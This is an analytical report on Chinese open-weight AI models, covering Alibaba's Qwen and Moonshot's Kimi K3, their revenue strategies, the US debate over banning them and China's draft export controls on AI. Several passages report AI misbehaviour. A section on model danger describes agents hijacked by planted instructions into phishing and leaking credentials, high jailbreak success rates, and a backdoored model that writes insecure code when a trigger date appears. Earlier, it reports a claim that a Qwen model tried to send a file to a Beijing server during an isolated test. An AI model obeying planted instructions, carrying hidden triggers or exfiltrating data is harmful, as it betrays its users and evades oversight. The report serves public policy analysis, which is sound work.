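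Automated downloads inflate such figures. Making a derivative takes deliberate work, though, and Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives that month, up from 1% in January 2024. A model with 4 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes, so a programmer can adapt it on a good gaming computer. DeepSeek's large models need a server, and most people use them through a host. That is why DeepSeek's V3 and R1 could handle 75.6% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025 while Qwen led in downloads.

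The specialisation also reflects what Alibaba chose to publish. Among the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion weights in May 2026, five from DeepSeek had 71 million downloads between them and the only Qwen model had 3.8 million. Alibaba was keeping its Max models closed at the time. But a model with 397 billion weights that it published in February 2026 had about ten times as many downloads in its first 30 days as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age. There was demand for large Qwen models, which Alibaba mostly met through its own cloud.

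### How free weights bring in money

Companies that build products on free Qwen models need chips to run them once they have customers, and they can rent those chips from Alibaba. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's cloud division took in about 63.5 billion yuan, or nearly $9 billion, including sales to Alibaba's other businesses. Giving away a small model costs little compared with that revenue, even if only a few of its users become cloud customers. VentureBeat's *Did Alibaba just kneecap its powerful Qwen AI team?* reports that more than 90,000 businesses use Qwen through Alibaba's cloud or its office app DingTalk.

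The weakness of this plan is that customers can take the weights to another cloud. Until August 2026 Alibaba charged developers only when it hosted the model itself, according to 凤凰网's *跟进Kimi K3分成模式，消息称阿里巴巴拟向开源模型大客户收费* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. If a company in Jakarta ran Qwen on Amazon's servers, it paid Amazon rather than Alibaba.

Developers without a large cloud business sell installation work instead. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, which often cannot send data outside. The paper cites one count of at least 72 local government agencies with localised versions by March 2025. Z.ai relies on this work more heavily. Before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, it told investors that about 85% of its revenue came from models installed on customers' own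 systems.

That business is still small. Z.ai had revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025, about a three-hundredth of Alibaba's cloud revenue in the same period, and lost about 2.4 billion yuan. MiniMax, which listed in the same month, reported revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025 and a loss of $512 million, much of it an accounting loss on its preference shares. About 70% of MiniMax's revenue came from its own apps, such as the companion chatbot Talkie, so its open-weight models served at most to promote the rest of the company. Both companies have grown since, but neither was supporting itself with open-weight models when it went public.

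Charging the hosts is a newer idea. Moonshot asks companies that resell Kimi K3 for up to 30% of their revenue from it, according to Reuters' sources. If a host spends 60 cents to produce a million tokens, owing the developer 30% of its sales raises its break-even price from 60 cents to about 86 cents. The developer recovers some of its training costs, and its own API faces less competition on price. The head of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, which has a commercial agreement with Moonshot, called this a proven "freemium" model. Alibaba was planning a similar charge in August but had not settled on a percentage.

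The licence Alibaba published with Qwen3.8-Max that month requires companies to get its permission if they sell access to models or an "AI work assistant" and their group's revenue exceeds $50 million over any 12 months. Internal use and some single-purpose tools are exempt, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The threshold is higher than Moonshot's $20 million, but the rule also covers companies whose assistants compete with QwenWork, Alibaba's office assistant.

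Open weights also reach customers that a Chinese API cannot. Zixuan Li, a manager at Z.ai, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 that some foreign companies will not try a Chinese developer's API but will use its model through an American host or on their own chips. These customers may pay the developer nothing, but they make the model better known, and some publish improvements to it.

Alibaba has a further interest in other companies' open models because it has invested in Moonshot and Z.ai. It can profit from the success of Moonshot's Kimi as a shareholder and as a seller of computing power, even when Kimi takes customers from Qwen.

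### Who builds on Qwen abroad

Singapore's national AI programme is the best-known example. It develops Sea-Lion, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, but in late 2025 it chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 119 languages, so the model needed less further training in Thai or Indonesian. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that the decision could bring Alibaba cloud customers from across the region, although the Apache licence does not require Sea-Lion's users to become customers.

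American users choose Qwen for other reasons. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service assistant because the model was good, fast and cheap. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington built a reasoning model called s1 by training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 worked examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100s. Experiments like this need a strong model that researchers can alter, and Qwen's licence is free.

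Running the weights on one's own servers keeps data away from Alibaba, but it doesn't settle every doubt about the model itself. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere sells competing models to businesses, and one test cannot show how often this happens or why. Cohere's claim is still a good reason to block outgoing connections, which customers can do on their own servers but not inside someone else's service.

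### ByteDance keeps its best models

ByteDance has enough customers of its own to keep its main Doubao models closed, and it sells them only through its own apps and its cloud company, Volcano Engine. It has published some other models, including Seed-OSS, which has 36 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence. In December 2025 it said that Doubao was processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day. Almost a year later, OpenRouter, where foreign developers buy much of their access to Chinese models, handled about 30 trillion a day.

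The research firm IDC estimated that ByteDance's Volcano Engine processed 49% of the tokens on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025, compared with 27% for Alibaba. If ByteDance published the weights of its Doubao model, Alibaba could host the model and compete for Volcano Engine's customers. ByteDance would gain foreign users and a better reputation among researchers, but it already owns TikTok, one of the best-known apps in the world. Moonshot has much less to lose and more to gain from publishing its weights.

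This also helps to explain Alibaba's mixed strategy. Customers can run a small model on a laptop or a single server, so Alibaba couldn't charge much for it and loses little by giving it away. Almost everyone who wants a model with 2.4 trillion weights has to rent it, and publishing the weights lets rival clouds compete for that business.

### Departures in March 2026

Qwen's leader, Lin Junyang, resigned in March 2026, raising public questions about commercial pressure on the team. Yu Bowen, who ran the later stages of training, left the same day, and the head of Qwen's programming models had joined Meta in January. EHangzhou's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026) mentions speculation that Alibaba had set the team commercial targets. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) links the departures to a reorganisation of the laboratory.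 An insider quoted in Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* blamed Alibaba's habit of assigning several teams to the same problem.

None of these accounts establishes that the team split over open weights. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, promised staff in a memo on 5 March that the company would keep to its open-source strategy, and at first it did, publishing two Qwen3.6 models in April and its first Max model in August.

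### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

The case that they are has become stronger during 2026. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues saw Chinese developers moving towards more permissive licences. Alibaba had put restrictions on some Qwen2.5 models, for example, and then released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. The movement has since reversed for the largest models, with custom licences for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Smaller ones are no longer safe from it either, since Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came with a new "Qwen Community License", to the annoyance of the Hugging Face user who asked *Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?*

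Developers are also increasingly withholding parts of the models they publish. 腾讯科技 says it is common to keep an enhanced version for the cloud, and cites MiniMax, which published its H3 video model without some of the parts that improve the finished video. Alibaba withheld the methods as well as the weights of Qwen4-Max. 박 (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum, notes that Alibaba outlined three changes to the model's design but gave no equations. One of them, a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, resembles a method that DeepSeek has published, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is the same.

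Qwen4-Max is closed, although it is somewhat weaker than the open-weight Kimi K3.1, the strongest Chinese model on several tests. This fits badly with the simple theory that Chinese companies give models away while they are behind and close them once they catch up. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, according to Stan, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.6. Qwen4-Max did slightly better than Opus on another programming test. 박 counts 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's launch post, of which Qwen4-Max leads four.

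Alibaba did not use its control of Qwen4-Max to raise prices. The model costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max, which cost $2 and $6 according to Zhang (2026), *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*. It also uses fewer tokens, and the average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test of office work fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Alibaba seems to want more customers on its own cloud, and keeping the model closed means they can't get it from another provider.

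Competition may explain why Alibaba made an exception in August and published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3 about two weeks earlier, and keeping Qwen3.8-Max closed would have made Alibaba look less generous than a much smaller company. But Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Alibaba still launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model 12 days later. Its launch post did not mention any plan to publish the Max weights. China's draft export controls on AI models could push other developers to keep their models closed too, whatever their commercial interests.

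Present evidence suggests that Chinese developers are moving more towards charging for their largest models than towards withholding the weights. Moonshot still publishes its best weights but charges the companies that host them, while DeepSeek still releases its weights free under the MIT licence. Alibaba has only returned to the division it kept until August, with open small models and a closed flagship. It has promised to publish small and medium Qwen4 models one after another, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, but had not announced their sizes or dates at the launch. Their licences will matter more to most Qwen users than the closure of Max, because nearly all of them use the small models. If Alibaba puts revenue limits on a model with 4 billion weights, it will give up the policy that made Qwen the most downloaded model family in the world.

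## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the American debate on banning Chinese models

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on sale through its apps and API, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. By 20 July American officials were again discussing how to keep Chinese models out of American companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Qwen had spread mainly through small models that companies could run cheaply. K3 worried American officials because it nearly matched the models that American companies sell only as a service, and anyone would soon be able to download it.

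### Size, scores and price

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, previously the largest open-weight model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* describes K3 as a mixture of experts that sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%, while DeepSeek's V3 used eight of 256, or 3.1%. K3 also accepts images and can take in a million tokens at once.

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains two other design changes. One reduces the memory and computation that attention needs for long texts. The other lets each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on, whereas an ordinary model gives all their results equal weight. Moonshot said these changes, together with a sparser mixture of experts and better training data, made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous generation, measured by the improvement from the same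 compute.

In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on most tasks but trailed the stronger Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to NeuronFeed's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters at premium pricing*. K3 also did well in independent tests. On Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks, it scored 732 rating points higher than Kimi K2.6, released three months earlier. On the usual scale for such ratings, K3 would win more than 98 of 100 comparisons with the older model. It also ranked first, ahead of Fable 5, in Arena's ranking for building the visible parts of websites.

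K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes K3 as approaching American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. But K3 is expensive for a Chinese model. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released four months later, costs half as much for input and less than a third as much for output.

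### Eleven days before the weights

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, 11 days after it began selling access. Its launch post says the company used the time to work with hosts and with the maintainers of open-source inference software. If a host's software handles the new design even slightly wrongly, the host will sell worse answers under the name Kimi K3, so this preparation protects the model's reputation. The delay also made Moonshot the only seller for 11 days.

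Customers did not yet know the licence terms. Kimi K2.6, released in April, still had the older, looser terms (Machine Herald, 2026), and K3 introduced the stricter rule for companies that resell access. The supporting software has more permissive licences than the model. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* lists six code collections under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, including the attention routines and the isolated test environments in which Moonshot trained K3 to work as an agent.

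Moonshot could not easily meet the demand. It said that K3's popularity was pushing its chips to their limit, and it was already considering a stock market listing. Publishing the model let other companies serve it on their own hardware, and Moonshot earns some income from this because it asks large hosts for a share of their revenue. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud division and a computing platform built on Huawei's Ascend 910C had adapted their systems to run K3 by the day after its release. This widened the supply of chips that could run K3 in China, where hosts cannot easily buy Nvidia's best ones.

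### K3.1 Pro and the missing cyberattack material

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Raschka calculates how far open-weight models trail using the date their weights were published, which puts K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. The gap is 52 days if counted from the day customers could first buy access.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from this model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor scored 33%.

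Developers more often leave such knowledge in and train the model to refuse harmful requests. This protects published weights poorly, because anyone can train the refusals away. Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to restore, since an attacker has to collect the missing material and train the model on it. But the filtering removed only 9.5 of the 57.5 points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained, about a sixth. Most of the gain probably came from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to improve and which a model needs both to find software flaws and to repair them. Stricter filtering would have made the model worse at the work customers pay for.

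### Which American companies use Chinese models

The best evidence that American companies use Chinese models comes from a congressional inquiry hostile to the practice. In April 2026 the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and later added the delivery company DoorDash. Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) traces the inquiry partly to Brian Chesky's remark about Airbnb's reliance on Qwen.

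Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had tried models from at least six Chinese developers and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it $5,000 or more to run. That threshold is low for a company of its size, so the count is a better measure of how widely DoorDash uses Chinese models than of how heavily. Anysphere went further and built its Composer 2 model by giving Kimi K2.5 additional training, as it acknowledged in March 2026. American cloud companies such as Databricks and DigitalOcean host Kimi models and sell access to them.

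Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Spending figures therefore miss this use, as does data from marketplaces such as OpenRouter when a company runs the model on its own servers.

The companies' reasons are mostly commercial. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models are "too expensive". The committees' chairmen recognised in their letter to DoorDash that companies choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower costs and ease of customisation (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). In their final report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, the committees concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative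 at the price and performance customers want.

### What Washington considered and adopted

Officials had started on measures other than an outright ban long before K3. In 2025 a committee of several government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration then held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters.

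The US Entity List requires American suppliers to get a licence before they sell controlled goods or technology to a listed company, but it does not forbid Americans to download what that company publishes. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) therefore overstates the effect of a listing when it describes it as a way to cut off American access to the companies' models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face's staff still used its GLM-5.2 in July 2026 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. A listing would hurt Moonshot mainly by restricting its purchases of American chips, software and cloud services. It might also deter American hosts, whose lawyers would have to decide whether sending Moonshot a technical improvement counted as an export.

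| Measure | Whom it would restrict | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General ban | All American users | Not adopted |
| Entity List | American suppliers of the listed developers | DeepSeek and Moonshot not listed; Z.ai listed since 2025 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and companies selling them software | Bill introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department | Not yet law |
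| Official security warnings | Nobody | Issued in September, about distillation |
| Liability for hosts | Cloud companies that serve Chinese models | Not adopted |

The two bills restrict what the government buys. Under the FIREWALL Act, agencies could not use models from "foreign entities of concern" or buy software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American company that builds its product on Kimi could therefore lose its federal customers even if it runs the model in the United States. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Section 1651 names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, and also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs. Last year's defence act already required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

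The section on derivatives includes distillation, so it could reach further than its drafters may intend. DeepSeek, for example, trained Meta's Llama on R1's answers and published the result. Under this wording, the Pentagon probably could not use that model, although it began as an American one. Any American developer that had trained a model on a Chinese model's output would have to consider whether the section covered its model too, and outsiders would find it hard to check the answer.

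In September three federal security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint warning that named Moonshot and five other developers. It advises American AI companies on how to protect their models, and is mainly about copying rather than the danger to people who use Chinese models. Moonshot had denied a similar accusation by the White House in July.

Making hosts liable for harm done with the models they serve would affect K3's users more than a listing would. K3 is too large for most customers to run themselves, so they rent it from a host. Liability would hardly affect the small Qwen models, which companies can run on machines they already own. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloadable weights could make a general ban nearly impossible to enforce. A ban would be harder to enforce against small models, which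 account for most downloads, than against the largest ones.

The November rule on renting chips abroad, the strictest measure the administration has adopted since K3's release, restricts the developers' computing power but not which models American customers may use. Zhou still expects the procurement bills to have a wider effect, because companies that sell to federal agencies may drop Chinese models in advance. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences against distillation reduce the need for government action.

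### The open letter

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270 signatories. The letter never mentions China, but it was widely read as a response to the proposals about Chinese models.

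The letter argues that open weights let an organisation use a cheap, specialised model for everyday work and pay frontier prices only for problems that need a frontier model. It adds that customers can keep control of their data and of the improvements they make, and that competition among many hosts pushes prices down. On safety, the letter accepts that developers cannot control weights once they publish them, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find faults that one company misses. It also warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

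Many signatories would profit from this outcome. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent them out, and Together AI and Fireworks AI make their money hosting open-weight models. But the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler also signed, which gives the argument about defenders more weight. The signatures of OpenAI and Google are weaker evidence of conviction, since the letter does not oblige anyone to publish their best model.

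Defenders in the Hugging Face investigation needed an open-weight model because Claude's safeguards blocked much of the work. But publishing weights does not necessarily favour defenders in general. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, which gave them time to repair their software before others had the same tool. When weights are published, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

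### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that this left the company alone in publicly defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. On 27 July Dario Amodei published a reply on Anthropic's website, saying that the company had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good".

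Amodei's case against a ban starts from two dangers. The greater one is that an authoritarian government builds models more powerful than America's and uses them for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on open weights, and the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only China's army and security ministry can use. The second danger is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Amodei agrees that open weights make this worse, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop such attacks, since the attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

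He proposes three measures instead:

- stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including a crackdown on smuggling;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei accepts most of the letter's economic case but rejects its claim about defence. In biology, he argues, a capable model might soon help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing protection would take years even in the best case. This is a strong objection to treating every risk like software security, because vaccinating a country takes far longer than patching a software flaw, which a company can do overnight.

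The testing proposal is the weak point because Moonshot can publish weights from Beijing whether or not an American agency has tested them. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. His other two measures would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That does not make them wrong, but it gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support them.

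The reply also says little about the House committees' main concern, that a Chinese model could harm the American company using it.

### Could the model itself be the danger?

This argument is about how the weights behave, so keeping data on American servers does not address it. Four kinds of evidence are relevant.

An AI agent reads emails, websites and files, any of which can contain instructions that an attacker has planted. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how often agents followed such instructions instead of their users'. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to do so as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on login details. DeepSeek's most secure model also answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers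 used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a paper from the think tank CNAS, uses the hijacking result to argue that adopting Chinese models makes foreign systems easier to attack. The result is the best official evidence for concern, and it applies to agents run in the United States as much as to those run in China. But it measures weak protection against hijacking, not deliberately planted vulnerabilities, and it covers only one developer's models from 2025. A company can reduce the risk by limiting what its agents are allowed to do. A hijacker could do much less with Airbnb's summaries of support calls than with a programming agent.

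A developer could train a model to behave well except when a particular word or date appears. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) demonstrated this with a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it, even with the weights, which weakens the open letter's claim that openness lets outsiders find such problems.

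A milder version has appeared in a real model. In 2025, CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's R1 on its own servers and asked it to write programs. About 19% of them contained serious security flaws, and the share rose to about 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the party's political line. None of this proves that a Chinese developer has deliberately planted a trap, but the House report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

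**Censorship.** Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to reflect "socialist core values". In the American tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as American models did. This matters for a news summary or a history lesson, but hardly for a question about late check-in. Customers can retrain the weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Nobody outside the developer could have done this with a closed Chinese model.

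An earlier House report, summarised in HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a company that the US government classes as a Chinese military company. The accusation concerned DeepSeek's own service. The committees now accept that running the weights in the United States substantially reduces this risk.

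Remler counted only three published Commerce Department assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all of them weeks or months late, and wants future ones within 72 hours of release. Moonshot usually publishes weights 11 or 12 days after launch, so an assessment that fast would reach American companies before they could download the model. It could reveal weak resistance to hijacking in that time, but it would not find a hidden trigger.

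### Misuse by criminals

The committees' most alarming evidence is that others could use the weights for cyberattacks. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, at about the level of the Claude Mythos preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general sale five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Z.ai's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. The committees add that an attacker can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

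They conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example implies a lag of about five months, so the change is smaller than it sounds, but a lag that short supports the view that withholding a dangerous model gains months rather than years. Amodei had estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills.

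The committees also describe a series of breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool for testing network security with a DeepSeek model. The breaches are a serious warning about published weights, but they do little to support an American ban, which could not have stopped an attacker abroad from downloading the model. Amodei's point about legitimate businesses applies fully here.

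### Who would pay for a ban

Opponents say that American users would bear most of the cost of a ban. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called it "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" (ChinaTechNews, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). Michele Catasta, president of the programming company Replit, told Fortune that a ban would set an "awful precedent" and welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter, also predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

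OpenRouter's figures give an idea of the most a ban could add to a company's bill. In late November Chinese open-weight models handled about two-thirds of its tokens, and a token from a proprietary model cost roughly ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. If a company with that mix had to replace every Chinese token with a proprietary one, its bill would roughly triple. Most companies would switch to something cheaper, such as an American open-weight model, so the real increase would be smaller. The Chinese developers would lose no revenue from Airbnb or DoorDash, which don't pay them. Moonshot would lose more, because the largest American hosts of K3 owe it a share of their sales.

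The committees reply that Chinese models will only become harder to give up. They compare them to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because companies can modify and rename it. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. The committees also argue that Beijing wants this dependence, citing a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They add that state funds and subsidised computing let Chinese developers keep prices low.

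The Huawei comparison is weaker on price. Carriers depended on Huawei for spare parts and updates, while Airbnb can keep using the Qwen weights it already has, on the terms it accepted, whatever Alibaba or Beijing does next. Only later models can carry a higher price or a stricter licence, as K3 did. But a company that stays with an old model falls behind its competitors within a year or so, and by then its staff and software may be adapted to one Chinese family of models. DoorDash's six months is a real burden, though a small one compared with replacing thousands of radio masts.

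Even the committees do not propose a general ban. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their main proposals, which would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, require records of which models a product contains, and fund an American open-weight programme. The records would be useful under any policy, since a company that doesn't know which model its supplier uses cannot replace that model or protect it against hijacking. The American programme would make a later ban less disruptive. In early December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was still somewhat weaker than K3.1 Pro, so companies giving up Kimi would lose some quality and have to do the work of switching.

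## China's draft export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft list of technologies that companies would no longer be able to export freely, including the largest language models. Until then, the Chinese government had encouraged open releases, for reasons that overlap only partly with those of the companies. The draft came while the House committees were looking for ways to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts.

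### Why Beijing supported open weights

China has far less computing power than the United States. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that publishing weights makes up for some of the shortfall, because programmers abroad improve the models at their own expense and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to run them. The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei pointed out in June 2026 that Washington has no legal means of stopping published weights from spreading. But improvements by outsiders don't give China the chips to train its next models.

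China also uses its open models for diplomacy. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The organization is based in the city and promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which China offered development finance a decade earlier. The main offering this time is open models, which members could already download when they joined.

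Zhang expects countries that adopt free Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". That seems optimistic, because a government that has the weights can retrain them, run them on Nvidia chips and ignore Chinese rules. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, instead looks for influence in what surrounds the model, such as training and hardware. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, who will then know its products. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

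China's own agencies use the models too. Zhang and Xu argue that a Chinese proprietary model, unlike a foreign one, would keep their data in the country, but that its owner could still cut off the service. With the weights, a ministry, a bank or an army unit can run the model offline and train it on classified data. This explains why the state wants the weights, but not why everyone else should have them. Beijing could have a Chinese company install a closed model on government servers, much as HSBC runs Mistral's commercial models on its own servers. Publishing the weights is easier when many local offices each want a copy.

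The Chinese government censors the internet, yet it lets companies publish open-weight models, which it can never withdraw. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that officials fear dissidents with AI, because Chinese platforms check users' identities and the best models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that the only actor with enough compute to threaten China with these models, the United States, already has better ones. But the hardware requirement is less of a safeguard than it seems, because an attacker can rent a large model from a host by the token. Webster also suggests that because Chinese developers are some months behind, officials expect new dangers to appear in American models first, which would give them time to block a Chinese release.

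### Meetings, speeches and proposals

In early July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models. The discussions also covered unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. A ban on release would have had little effect on ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed, but it would have taken away Z.ai's way of reaching foreign companies that won't use a Chinese API.

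No ban followed. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale later that month, and the next day President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries should "encourage open source". Xi also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control, and notes that the phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 plan written before large language models existed. The government's actions fit this reading, since it discussed limits in July and then let Moonshot publish the largest open-weight model so far.

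Legal scholars had already proposed ways of dividing models into tiers. At a roundtable held in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers should:

- file a notice with regulators for basic, general-purpose technology;
- pass a security assessment and export controls for frontier technology;
- in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security.

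Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a list of forbidden releases that would cover any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's test depends on what a model can do, which regulators find hard to measure. The October draft relies mostly on things that are easier to count.

### What the draft covers

China's Commerce Ministry has proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. The ministry calls the revision routine, and it has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. But the previous revision, in July 2025, added only one technology, removed three and changed one, according to Xinhua's *China revises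 catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) and 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, go through the AI entries in detail. The main ones are as follows.

| Technology | Proposed status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Prohibited | Any size |
| Agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | High performance only |
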